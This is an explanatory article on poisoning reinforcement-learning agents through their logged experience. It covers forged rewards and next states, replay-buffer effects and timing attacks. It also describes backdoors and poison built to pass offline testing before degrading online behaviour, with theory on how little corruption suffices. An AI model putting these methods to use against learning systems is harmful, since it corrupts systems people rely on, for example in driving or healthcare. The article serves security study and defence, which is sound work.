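# Data poisoning of online reinforcement learning through logged experience, and how provenance and anomaly checks defend against it

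## What does it mean to poison an agent through its logs?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many agents keep learning after they are deployed, using a log of past situations, the actions they took and what followed. Deliberately corrupting that log is a form of data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. NIST traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

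Unlike an image classifier, an agent that learns from its own logs affects its future training data, because what it learns determines how it acts and therefore what goes into the log next.

### The terms, on a news site

An agent on a news site might choose the article at the top of the front page. The *state* is the information the agent has when it chooses, which includes the topics the reader has clicked on before and perhaps the reader's location and age. The *action* is the article it shows. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, here 1 for a click and 0 for none. The *next state* is the state at the reader's next visit, with the click history updated. These four make up a *transition*, the unit of experience recorded in the log. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) uses the notation ⟨s, a, r, s′⟩ for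 a transition. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

A *Q-value* is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An action's Q-value equals its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q-value of the next action. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a click gives a reward of 1. A politics story has a 40% chance of a click and leaves the reader in a state worth 1.5 in future reward, while a sports story has a 30% chance and leads to a state worth 2.0. The Q-value is 0.4 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.75 for politics and 0.3 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.1 for sports, so an agent that follows its Q-values shows sports.

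An attacker can corrupt either of the sum's two terms. *Reward poisoning* changes only the recorded rewards. *Transition poisoning* changes the recorded next states or inserts whole false transitions.

Some learners use each batch of experience once and then discard it. Others keep past transitions in a *replay buffer* and sample from it repeatedly, so a single false record can affect many updates.

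### Online, offline and in between

In *online* reinforcement learning, the agent learns while it acts. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) describe this cycle in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*. The agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, updates the policy from that batch, and collects the next batch with the new policy. Their attacker reads each batch and may change it before the update. This is hard because the attacker has to choose how to change the current batch without seeing later ones, which the agent has not yet produced.

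In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log and collects no new data during training. An attacker can study the whole log before altering it, and the agent cannot test an action to find out whether the log is wrong about it. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a plausible scenario in which people share their experience data openly, developers train on it to save resources, and one of the providers or processors is malicious.

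Periodic retraining on fresh logs sits between offline and online learning. Each run is offline, but the resulting model is deployed and its actions generate the next log. This creates the same feedback loop as online learning, with less frequent updates. The updates can still come quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) reports that Cursor uses users' responses to its coding model to produce a new version as often as every five hours. NIST gives an example from outside reinforcement learning. Systems that detect attacks on industrial plants often retrain on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual drift in the signals. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can cause the detector to miss the real attack later.

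Poisoning changes an agent's policy, and the change can outlast the attacker's access. An *evasion* attack instead alters what a trained agent observes when it makes a decision, which causes an error but leaves the policy as it was. The distinction is less clear for agents that adapt without changing their trained parameters. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that work out a new task from the record of their recent interactions, and false rewards in that record count as poisoning even though they arrive after training. Tampering directly with a model's parameters is a separate attack, which *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) calls model poisoning. The paper treats data poisoning as the more realistic threat because the attacker only needs to influence the data stream.

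### The path of a record

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a working pipeline in unusual detail. Microsoft's Decision Service became the production default for the MSN homepage in early 2016, choosing articles for tens of millions of users. It treats every choice as self-contained, so its records have no next state. Each record instead includes the probability with which the system picked the article. The table follows a record through this pipeline, with a filter and a replay buffer added because other learners have them. The last column is an inference from the design.

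| Stage | What happens | Who could change the record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The site assembles what it knows about the reader | The reader; other programs that update the profile; for a robot, anyone who can reach a sensor |
| Decision | The system picks an article and logs context, choice and probability under an event key | Anyone who controls the web server |
| Reward | The reader's browser reports a click, quoting the key | The reader; software in the browser; anyone who can send a report with a valid key |
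| Join | A service waits ten minutes for the click and pairs it with the decision; if none comes, it can enter a default such as 0 | Anyone who can block or delay the report |
| Store | The record goes to the learner and into cloud storage | Staff or intruders with write access; suppliers of outside data |
| Filter | Automatic checks flag or drop odd records | Whoever sets the rules |
| Buffer and update | The learner samples records and adjusts the policy | Anyone with access to the buffer |
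| Redeployment | A new model goes live every five minutes and picks the next articles | Tampering here is model poisoning |

The reward stage stands out because its data originates on machines the operator does not own. MSN's own servers choose the article, but the clicks that drive the learning come straight from users' browsers. Sun and colleagues explain that someone attacking a recommender can fake a click or block a real one. The attacker can also raise a teenager's recorded age, which could lead to inappropriate recommendations, or add a false entry to the agent's list of past recommendations.

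The effect of a false click also depends on the logged probability. To judge a policy fairly from data that another policy collected, the Decision Service divides each reward by the probability of the action that earned it. MSN chose articles at random 33% of the time. With twenty articles on offer, an article that the current policy does not favour appears with probability 0.33/20, or about 0.017, so one click on it counts as roughly 61. A click on the favoured article counts as about 1.5. The correction is statistically sound, but it gives a false click on an unfavoured article about 40 times the weight of one on the favoured article.

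### Four ways in, and one without an attacker

An attacker may want the log to show interest in an article that readers do not care for. They can change a stored 0 to a 1, add a page visit that never happened, falsify a click report on its way to the logger, or pay people to click.

Altering stored records requires write access. *CS-GBA* (2026), an attack on offline learners, assumes an attacker who can change the state, action and reward of chosen transitions in a dataset but cannot interfere with the training process or the environment.

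Inserting records can take much less access. *SkillJack* (2026) studies agents that distil past experience into reusable skills. Its attacker cannot write to the skill library and only needs to get a false record into the material the agent learns from, through planted content, a shared pool of experience or a compromised dataset. The system then distils the false record into a skill.

In the third case, the data is false before it is logged. Li and colleagues place their attacker between the environment and the agent, where it replaces the true reward and next state with false ones. To avoid notice, it uses only next states that the environment could have produced. The logger accurately records what it receives, so a signature applied at that point would authenticate a false value.

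In the fourth case, the attacker poisons the agent without falsifying any records. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that where human feedback determines the reward, a user can give malicious feedback. Li and colleagues give the example of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that coordinated Twitter users steered into racist output. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a purer form, in which the attacker controls another agent in the learner's environment and changes only how that agent behaves.

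Bad faith is the hardest of the four for a record-keeping system to catch, but it also restricts the attacker the most. Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate this restriction with a toy game. The learner earns 1 for matching its peer's action, *a* or *b*, 0 for a mismatch, and some amount *r* between 0 and 1 for doing nothing. The attacker wants it to do nothing. The best tactic is to make the peer unpredictable, but the learner can match even a coin flip half the time, so the attack works only if *r* exceeds one half by the required margin. An attacker who could edit rewards would just raise *r* above 1. Mohammadi and colleagues also prove that, in general, even deciding whether such an attack can succeed is NP-hard (computationally intractable in the worst case, as far as anyone knows), whereas an attacker with unlimited control over rewards can always succeed.

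A faulty logger can do similar damage without an attacker, and someone inspecting the damaged policy may be unable to tell a bug from malice. Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* recounts an outage at Google involving a model that retrained daily on the previous day's queries. An upstream data-fetching call began to fail for some of the data and returned the error code −1. Because −1 was a legal value for that field, the error codes entered the training data unnoticed, and the model quickly learned to predict −1. Agarwal and colleagues encountered less obvious logging errors. MSN's editors sometimes lock an article in place, and a typical system records the editors' choice with the probability of the algorithm's choice. In other cases, a separate process updates a reader's features after the decision, so the learner trains on a different context from the one the agent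 acted on.

### What the attacker wants and knows

The attacker's crudest aim is to make the agent learn a policy that earns as little reward as possible. A second is to teach it a *target policy*, a behaviour the attacker has chosen, such as showing one publisher's articles to everyone. The third is to plant a *backdoor*, so that the agent behaves normally until a chosen signal appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants. CS-GBA describes these two requirements as conflicting, since the poisoned policy must respond to the signal but also perform about as well as a clean one whenever the signal is absent. NIST notes that backdoors require control over inputs at deployment as well as over training data, because somebody has to present the signal.

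Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker who starts out knowing nothing about the environment will usually find it harder to cause general harm than to steer the agent to a target policy, because the attacker must first discover what the worst behaviour is and then lead the agent to it.

Strictly, a *white-box* attacker knows both the learner and the environment, and a *black-box* attacker sees only the data passing between them. Published attacks use the terms more loosely. The white-box attacker of Sun and colleagues knows the agent's algorithm and current policy but not how the environment works. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who knows the true rewards and transition probabilities but not the agent's algorithm. The attacker in CS-GBA counts as black-box despite having full access to the training set. The attacker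 of Xu, Zeng and Singh knows neither the algorithm nor the environment and lacks the memory to learn from past observations, which makes its successes more worrying. A defence, however, should be judged by whether it withstands a well-informed attacker.

### Three measures of corruption

Studies measure the amount of poison in three ways. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training records that the attacker has changed or added; CS-GBA, for example, caps this at around 5%. The *attack cost* is the total size of all changes. The third measure is the largest change to any single record.

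In a hypothetical example, a log records 1,000 visits to one article, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and three attackers all want the article to look more popular.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack cost | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 0s become 1s | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| Every reward rises by 0.01 | 100% | 10 | 0.01 |
| One reward rises by 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |

All three attacks raise the article's average reward by exactly 0.01 and have the same attack cost. The second has a poisoning rate a thousand times that of the third, but the third makes the largest change to a single reward and the second makes the smallest. The ten false clicks fall between them on both measures. A filter that accepts only rewards of 0 and 1 stops the second and third attacks completely but lets the false clicks through. These measures can't be converted into one another without the details of the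 learner and its filters.

The choice of unit depends partly on the setting. Rakhsha and colleagues measure offline attacks by the largest change and online attacks by the sum of changes over time, since an online attacker makes a new change at every step. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier offline attacks for their rigid limit on each record, which keeps an attacker from concentrating changes on the records where they would have the most effect.

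Limits on an attack can be hard to compare even when they are in the same unit. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) caps the change to the reward per step at 3 in MountainCar, a task about driving a car out of a valley, and at 50 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The two tasks use different reward scales, so the higher cap is not evidence that the HalfCheetah learner is harder to poison. Papers also use the same symbol, *C*, for budgets they measure differently. Sun and colleagues count poisoned iterations, and in some of their experiments one iteration holds 80 records. Xu, Zeng and Singh count single time steps, and the 2023 paper adds up the sizes of the changes.

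## How does a false record change what the agent learns and does next?

Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning methods, keeps a table with a Q-value for every action in every state. Each transition it reads changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the value of taking action *a* in state *s*. The record supplies the reward *r* and the next state *s′*. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available in *s′*, and the discount factor γ scales it down. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is called the *target*, which is an estimate of the action's value based on this one record. The bracketed term is the target minus the current estimate, and the *step size* α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes.

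The update rule contains no check on whether a record is true. Its target also includes one of the agent's own estimates, so an error about one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

### Eight false records

Suppose the true reward in state *s* is 1.0 for action A and 0.6 for action B, and the task ends after either one. The learner sets α to 1/n for the nth record of an action, which makes each Q-value the average of that action's logged rewards. It has 90 true records of A, so its Q-value for A is 1.0.

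An attacker inserts 8 forged records of A with a reward of −4. The rewards for A then sum to 90 − 32 = 58, and the average falls to 58/98 = 0.592. B now looks better, so an agent that follows its Q-values switches to it. With seven forged records, A's average would have been 0.639.

Many learners clip rewards to a fixed range. If the range is 0 to 1, the worst reward the attacker can log is 0, and the attacker needs 61 forged records to push A below B (90/151 = 0.596). Clipping thus raises the share of A's records that must be false from 8% to 40%. An attacker who can overwrite true records needs only 37 zeros, because each zero also removes a 1.

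When an agent averages its rewards, each new record counts for less than the one before. Agents in changing environments often hold the step size α constant instead, so that older records lose influence. With α at 0.1, a single forged reward of −4 lowers the estimate for A from 1.0 to 0.5. If rewards are clipped, five forged zeros in a row lower it from 1.0 to about 0.59. These drops are the same whether the agent had previously received 1.0 from A ninety times or ninety thousand times.

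These counts belong to this example, and general results on the minimum cost of an attack have to consider the whole environment.

### When the agent stops looking

Once the averaging agent prefers B, it logs true records of B, which don't correct its estimate of A. If it explores by trying A in 5% of its steps, it needs about 60 steps to collect the three true records that raise its estimate of A above B's (61/101 = 0.604). If it never explores, it never returns to A and loses 0.4 in reward at every step, even after the attack ends.

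The attacker can make recovery much slower by forging more records than it needs to flip the agent's choice. Eight records are enough to flip it. With 16, A needs 95 true visits, or about 1,900 steps, to recover.

The damage also reaches the state before *s*. Suppose one action there leads to *s* and gives no reward itself. With γ at 0.9, that action was worth 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. After the attack, the best the agent expects from *s* is 0.6, so the value of going there falls to 0.54. If the earlier state offers an alternative worth 0.7, the agent takes it, and no new records from *s* arrive to correct the error. Exploration helps less than before, because an agent that explores 5% of the time in both states tries A on only one in 400 visits to the earlier state. The three corrections therefore take about 1,200 visits. Even then, the agent does not choose to return to *s* until A's estimate exceeds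 0.778, the point at which the route through *s* is worth more than 0.7. Reaching that estimate takes 83 true visits in all.

Sun and colleagues conclude that, because of this loop, the same amount of poison can do more damage to a reinforcement learner than to a classifier. They warn that the loop also makes the outcome harder for the attacker to control. An attacker may lure the agent into an action that brings less immediate reward but leads, several steps later, to a much better state. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, random changes to the rewards sometimes left the agent better off than no attack at all.

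### Which field is false

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) groups attacks on standard reinforcement learning by what they corrupt, such as rewards, actions or the environment's transitions. The attacker's choice of target matters because of how the update rule uses each of these.

A forged reward enters the target directly, so lowering the reward by 1 lowers the target by 1, whatever the agent's current value estimates are. An attacker can therefore easily plan the effect, but clipping rewards limits it.

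A forged next state changes the learning target through the term γ max Q(s′, a′), so its effect depends on the agent's current value estimate for the false state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, a state that yields a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 10. Replacing a next state of value 0 with that one raises the target by 9, while a forged reward within the range can change it by at most 1. Clipping the rewards does not prevent this, because the reward in the record can be genuine.

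The attacker in Li and colleagues' paper does not know the environment's transition probabilities and uses a less precise method. With probability δ, it replaces the true next state with one drawn uniformly at random from the states that could have followed. If P is the true distribution of next states and U is the uniform distribution over those possible states, the learner sees (1 − δ)P + δU. The attacker can only make an action's outcomes look more random and cannot choose where the action appears to lead.

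In experiments, the damage depended on which field was corrupted. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, added random noise to 30% of the transitions in a dataset, one field at a time, and trained several offline learners on the result. Implicit Q-learning, which imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those with good outcomes, still performed well with noisy states, actions or rewards, but did badly with noisy next states. Noisy rewards barely changed the distribution of its targets. Noisy next states made that distribution *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values became much more common than in a bell curve, and extreme targets strongly influence a learner that minimises squared error. Behaviour cloning, which copies the logged actions and ignores rewards and next states, lost only 0.4% of its performance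 on average.

Forged rewards can do harm because, unlike random noise in the rewards, which largely averages out, they can all push the same way, as the eight forged records in the example do.

A forged action credits an outcome to the wrong choice, so the attacker can use only outcomes that really happened. Relabelling records of B as A can never push A's average below 0.6, because the mixture contains only 1.0s and 0.6s. With 90 true records of each action, the attacker would have to swap the labels on 46 records in each direction, more than half the log, before B came out ahead. Sun and colleagues show that changing a stored action has the same effect on learning as interfering with the machinery that carries it out. If a car's controller decides to steer 90 degrees and someone's push on the wheel makes it 100, the log pairs the intended 90 degrees with the results of 100. The agent can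 easily detect a changed record by comparing the stored action with the one it chose, but this check misses the push on the wheel because the log still holds the intended action.

A forged observation can make the agent attribute a real outcome to the wrong state. If the agent uses a table, it records the outcome in the wrong state's row. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so the error also spreads to similar states. Each observation usually appears in two records, as the next state of one and the starting state of the following one. Falsifying a sensor reading before it reaches the logger therefore corrupts both records, and it can also change the agent's immediate choice of action. Some agents plan with a learned model of the environment, which false transitions in the fine-tuning data can corrupt, as in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*.

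### Records that come round again

If at each step a learner adds one record to its replay buffer and trains on 256 records drawn from the buffer at random, it uses each record about 256 times before discarding it. Buffer size doesn't change this figure, because a larger buffer keeps each record longer but draws it less often.

Replay mainly prolongs the damage from a false record. It does not increase that record's share of the training data, because true records are replayed equally often. If the learner with α fixed at 0.1 reads each record once, three true visits repair the harm from a forged −4, raising the estimate from 0.5 to 0.55, 0.595 and then 0.636. If the false record stays in a buffer, it lowers the estimate again each time the learner draws it. The learner also recomputes the target at each draw, so a false next state that was worth little when the attacker wrote it can do more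 damage later if the agent has come to value that state highly.

A buffer full of old true records offers some protection at first, because they dilute the new false ones. That protection can run out because buffers commonly discard their oldest records first, and an agent that has stopped choosing A adds no new records of it. The buffer then discards the 90 true records of A before the 8 forged ones, so for a while its only evidence about A is forged.

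Sun and colleagues tested their attack on soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm with a replay buffer. At every iteration, they altered the rewards in the samples the agent drew from the buffer, which significantly reduced the reward it earned. They add that an attacker who cannot see which records the agent draws could still alter or insert records in the buffer.

### Steering a learner without seeing ahead

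The attacker in the worked example inserts a single batch of records, but an attacker who keeps changing the data can adjust each change to the learner's response. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2020) treats this as a control problem, in which the attacker chooses a series of inputs to drive the learner to a desired condition with little effort.

At each step the environment produces a data point *z*. The attacker sees *z* and the learner's current parameters θ, and replaces *z* with an altered point *a*. The learner then updates θ using *a*. The attacker's penalty for the step is the size of the change from *z* to *a*, plus a weight λ times a measure of θ's distance from the attacker's target. The attacker tries to minimise the discounted sum of these penalties. Choosing *a* is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, with θ and *z* as the state and *a* as the action.

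The attacker does not know what data will arrive next or their distribution, so it estimates the distribution from the data it has already seen. It then uses simulated data to plan changes several steps ahead, makes only the first change, and plans again when the next data point arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control.

In one test, the learner sorts a stream of numbers into two groups and tracks the centre of each. The numbers cluster around −1 and +1, so the learner's centres, which start at −2 and +2, would normally move inward. The attacker wants to move them outward, to −3 and +3.

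| Attacker | Discounted cost over 500 steps |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy: minimises the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead by numerical optimisation | 1,265 |
| Uses a plan learned by reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker changed each point a little and never moved the centres far. The planning attackers made large changes early, accepted the penalty for them, and then needed only small changes to hold the centres in place. Not knowing the future data points raised their penalty by less than 1%.

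Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attacker who has to estimate the data distribution incurs at most γCε/(1 − γ)² more cost than one who knows it, where C is the largest possible cost of one step and ε is the total error in the estimated distribution. With their γ of 0.99, this bound exceeds the largest total cost any attack could incur unless ε is below about 0.01. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the bound that an attacker doesn't need foresight.

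It is less clear how far that evidence applies to reinforcement learning. These tests attack clustering and classification programs, and what those programs learn does not affect the data they receive next. A reinforcement learner's next data depend on its policy, so an attacker planning ahead would also have to predict how the poisoned agent will behave and how the environment will respond. The attacker would also need to see the agent's parameters at every step, which few outsiders can do.

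### Choosing the moment

Sun and colleagues study an attacker that cannot experiment in the environment and learns about it only from the agent's own batches of experience. Like the greedy attacker above, it considers only the next update. Much of its strength comes from choosing which updates to attack.

The attacker uses a copy of the learner to decide which batches to poison. For each batch, it computes the policy the learner would reach from the clean data and the policy the learner would reach after the most damaging change within a size limit. If the two policies differ by more than they did for most earlier batches, the attacker poisons the batch. Otherwise it leaves the batch unchanged, because it can poison only a limited number.

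This comparison is based on the *stability radius* of an update. For a learning algorithm *f*, a current policy π and a batch O, the radius is the size of the smallest change to O that can make the new policy differ from the clean one by more than a chosen amount δ in at least one state. An update with a small radius is vulnerable. The attacker looks for updates where a change of the permitted size has an unusually large effect, without calculating the radius.

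The worked example shows that the same log can be harder to poison at some times than at others. With α at 0.1 and A's estimate at 1.0, the attacker has to lower a single reward by more than 4 to push A below B. If A's estimate is 0.65, perhaps because the agent is still learning, a reduction of just over 0.85 is enough. That takes the reward from 1 to just under 0.15, which is within the clipped range.

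Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from poison smaller than the radius, but the guarantee is weak. The limit contains the factor δ²/(1 − γ)², which equals 10,000δ² at the γ of 0.99 used in their experiments. It also covers only a single update, but an attacker can make small changes to many.

The attack was tested on four learning algorithms and five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a two-legged robot walk. To isolate the effect of timing, a second version made the same kind of changes to randomly chosen batches. The attack with deliberate timing reduced the agent's reward further in almost all cases. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it stopped the agent from learning to hop forward, while random changes under the same limits had almost no effect. In one test, an attacker who could choose at each iteration whether to falsify states, actions or rewards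 did considerably better than one restricted to a single field.

The attack still worked, but less well, when the attacker could not see the agent's policy and had to train its own copy on the same data. This attacker still knew which learning algorithm the agent used. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore offers only partial protection, particularly if its developer has published the training method.

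### Poison that passes the test

Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024), in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, built an attack meant to get a poisoned policy past testing before deployment. It targets an agent that trains offline and then continues learning online, a common arrangement because it reduces trial and error. The attacker changes rewards only in the offline log, aiming for a policy that performs normally at the end of offline training and deteriorates when online learning begins.

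Offline learners tend to overrate actions that never appear in the log, because no record shows that a high estimate is wrong. Conservative Q-learning, the offline method that Yu and colleagues attack, counters this by keeping its value estimates (Q-values) for unfamiliar actions low. An attacker who raises all the Q-values by about the same amount undoes this safeguard without changing which action ranks highest.

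The worked example can be extended with a third action, C, which never appears in the log. Its true reward is −1, but the learner gives it a cautious estimate of 0.2. The attacker raises every estimate by 1, to 2.0 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.2 for C. The agent still chooses A and passes every test. Once online, it learns from true rewards, and A's estimate falls towards 1.0. When it drops below B's, the agent switches to B, whose estimate then falls towards 0.6. Once both estimates are below 1.2, C's is the highest, and the agent starts choosing C despite its negative reward. This happens even though every record since deployment has been true, because those records corrected the estimates for A and B while C's was still inflated.

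Because a real attacker cannot edit Q-values directly, Yu and colleagues' attacker trains its own stand-in for the victim and uses it to find reward changes that raise the estimated values of unfamiliar actions. A draft of their paper, *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, reports that the poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones throughout offline training in every task, averaged over five runs.

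| Task | What the attacker changed | Return during online learning |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes | Any reward, by 0.1 on average | Fell from 0.65 to 0.3 |
| Hopper | 2% of rewards, by up to 5 each | Fell from 3,000 to 2,600 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged robot | 2% of rewards, by up to 5 each | Fell from 3,800 to 2,500 |

Raising the same number of rewards by a fixed amount was much less effective. It left the return in Frozen Lake above 0.45 and barely changed the return in Hopper. In Walker2d, agents trained on clean data or with the fixed increase fluctuated between 3,200 and 4,000, so the drop to 2,500 is outside the normal fluctuation for this kind of training. The corresponding drop in Hopper was smaller, at about 13%, although an attacker who could see the victim's model brought the return down to 2,000.

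The individual changes were large enough that a simple filter might catch some of them. Hopper's rewards run from 0 to 6, so a change of up to 5 could push some outside that range. The damage was also temporary, since the agent eventually recovers as it gathers true experience. Recovery may be slowed because the victim keeps its offline buffer in the online phase and continues to sample the poisoned records. A temporary drop in performance matters little for a simulated robot, but Yu and colleagues are concerned with uses such as driving and healthcare, where one bad period could do lasting harm.

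An offline test can miss corruption even when nobody designed the corruption to evade it. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, trained policies on randomly corrupted data and found that they gave some probability to many poor actions. Offline tests normally have the agent take its most probable action, so these poor actions hardly affect the score. Online, the agent explores by sampling from the whole policy, so it sometimes takes them. In a small maze, the corrupted agent took longer routes and collected worse data as a result.

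He and colleagues also examined a version of implicit Q-learning that Yang and colleagues had modified to resist extreme targets. Its policy put more probability on poor actions than the unmodified learner's did. The modification had made the Q-values steadier but apparently made the policy worse, so a robustness test that measures only offline performance could favour a learner that explores badly once deployed. Testing the policy with exploration switched on, as it will be in deployment, would expose this problem. It would not catch the attack of Yu and colleagues, because that damage appears only after the agent starts updating on new data.

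## How much corruption does theory say is needed?

Eight forged records were enough to switch the agent in the worked example from action A to action B, or 61 if the agent clipped its rewards. Theorists usually ask more broadly how the total corruption an attacker needs grows as the agent keeps learning. They divide experience into *episodes*, each a run of up to H steps after which the environment resets, and add up the size of all the attacker's changes over T episodes.

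An attack is *efficient* if its total corruption grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, written o(T), and the agent follows the target policy in all but o(T) episodes. For example, a total that grows like √T is 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average corruption per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If such an attack exists, limiting the average corruption per episode to any fixed positive amount won't protect the agent in the long run.

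*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied this standard to bandits, which are single-state problems where the agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions. The attacker lowers the reward of every action except the target. Against common bandit learners, the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards grows only with the logarithm of T.

### Why a good learner is cheap to steer

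A learner's *regret* is the reward it has lost so far by not following the best policy from the start. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so its mistakes become rarer over time. But the learner judges mistakes by the rewards it sees, and an attacker who controls those rewards can make the target policy look best. The learner then treats departures from the target as mistakes and makes them less and less often. If the attacker falsifies rewards only when the agent departs from the target, it needs to do so less and less often too.

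Suppose A is worth 1.0, B is worth 0.6, each episode is a single choice, and the attacker wants the agent to choose B. The attacker reports 0.5 whenever the agent tries A, so A looks 0.1 worse than B. If the agent's regret after a million episodes is at most 1,000, it can have tried A at most 10,000 times. Each false report changes the reward by 0.5, so the changes total at most 5,000. Reporting 1.1 for B would create the same gap, but the attacker would have to change the reward by 0.5 in nearly every episode, for a total of almost 500,000.

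Larger changes to the reported reward can also require less total corruption. If the attacker reports 0 for A, the gap is 0.6, and a learner with the same regret tries A at most 1,667 times. If each change counts as 1, the total corruption is at most 1,667. An attacker who wants to keep every change small therefore has to make many more of them.

These results assume that the attacker is present from the first episode. In the earlier example, the attacker arrived after the agent had logged 90 true records of A, so it had to outweigh them. An attacker present from the start prevents that evidence from building up.

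### The least change that makes a policy optimal

Rakhsha and colleagues worked out how much an attacker must change an environment to make a chosen policy the best one. They require the target policy to beat every other policy by a margin ε in average reward per step. The attacker only needs to check this against the target's *neighbours*, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. In an environment with 100 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, but the target has only 100 neighbours.

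If the attacker leaves the target's own rewards alone, the smallest sufficient cut to the reward for action *a* in state *s* is

χ(s, a) = max(0, ρ′ − ρ + ε) / μ′(s)

Here ρ is the average reward of the target policy, ρ′ is the average reward of the neighbour that takes *a* in *s*, and μ′(s) is the share of its time that this neighbour spends in *s*. If ρ is 0.50, ρ′ is 0.52, ε is 0.01, and the neighbour spends 10% of its time in *s*, the cut must be (0.02 + 0.01)/0.1 = 0.3. If it spends only 1% of its time there, the cut must be 3, because a change in a rarely visited state has little effect on the average.

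This attack is always possible when rewards can take any value. Planning it took 0.6 seconds for a 100-state environment. During online learning, the total corruption is at most the largest reward cut times the number of times the agent doesn't take the action the attacker wants, so the attack needs little corruption against a no-regret learner.

Changing where actions lead is harder than changing rewards. If every action in every state gives the same reward, changing the transitions cannot make one policy better than another. Rakhsha and colleagues' attack makes actions that differ from the target policy's lead more often to the state from which the target policy does worst. This works only if the policy does badly enough from that state. In their four-state test environment, reward attacks were possible at every margin ε they tried, but transition attacks became impossible once ε exceeded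 0.85.

Their simulations also show that the best attack on a fixed environment can be a poor one against an online learner. In a fixed environment, an attacker who may also raise the target action's reward needs much smaller changes. Against an online learner, that attack alters the reward every time the agent takes the target action, and its total corruption grew in proportion to time. The average corruption per step shrank towards zero when the attack left the target action unchanged.

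### A limit on each change

A filter that rejects large changes restricts the attacker differently, by limiting the size of each change. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change each of a Q-learner's rewards by at most Δ.

An attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ can shift a Q-value by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ). Raising one action's value and lowering another's can therefore close a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). If the best action's Q-value exceeds the second-best's by more than this in every state, the agent still learns the right policy. With γ = 0.9 and a smallest gap of 0.4, this guarantee holds for any Δ below 0.02.

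Zhang and colleagues derived four thresholds and calculated them for a small example. The agent moves left or right along a chain of five states, losing 0.1 reward per move and earning a reward of 1 at the right-hand end. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end.

| Limit on each change | What follows | Value in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Below Δ₁ | The agent eventually learns the best policy | 0.0069 |
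| Below Δ₂ | The attacker cannot hold the agent to the target, though the agent may not settle on the best policy | 0.0069 |
| Above Δ₃ | A fixed attack succeeds in all but a finite number of rounds | 0.132 |
| Above Δ₄ | An adaptive attack succeeds quickly | 1 |

When the limit on corruption is between 0.0069 (Δ₂) and 0.132 (Δ₃), the thresholds do not show whether an attack can succeed. In this case Δ₃ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times Δ₂, which is 19 times when γ is 0.9 and would be 199 times if γ were 0.99. The smallest limit at which an attack can succeed in the chain is probably closer to 0.0069 than to 0.132, since attacks found by computer search still succeeded with a limit of 0.1.

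A *fixed* attack always makes the same change to the same transition. It relies on the agent's own exploration to reach every state and try every action, which can take time exponential in the number of states. An *adaptive* attack also uses the agent's current Q-values. It gives false rewards to steer the agent to one target state after another, starting with the most distant so that later steering does not undo what the agent has already been taught. Zhang and colleagues prove that the time this attack needs grows only polynomially in settings such as grids, if the attacker targets few states.

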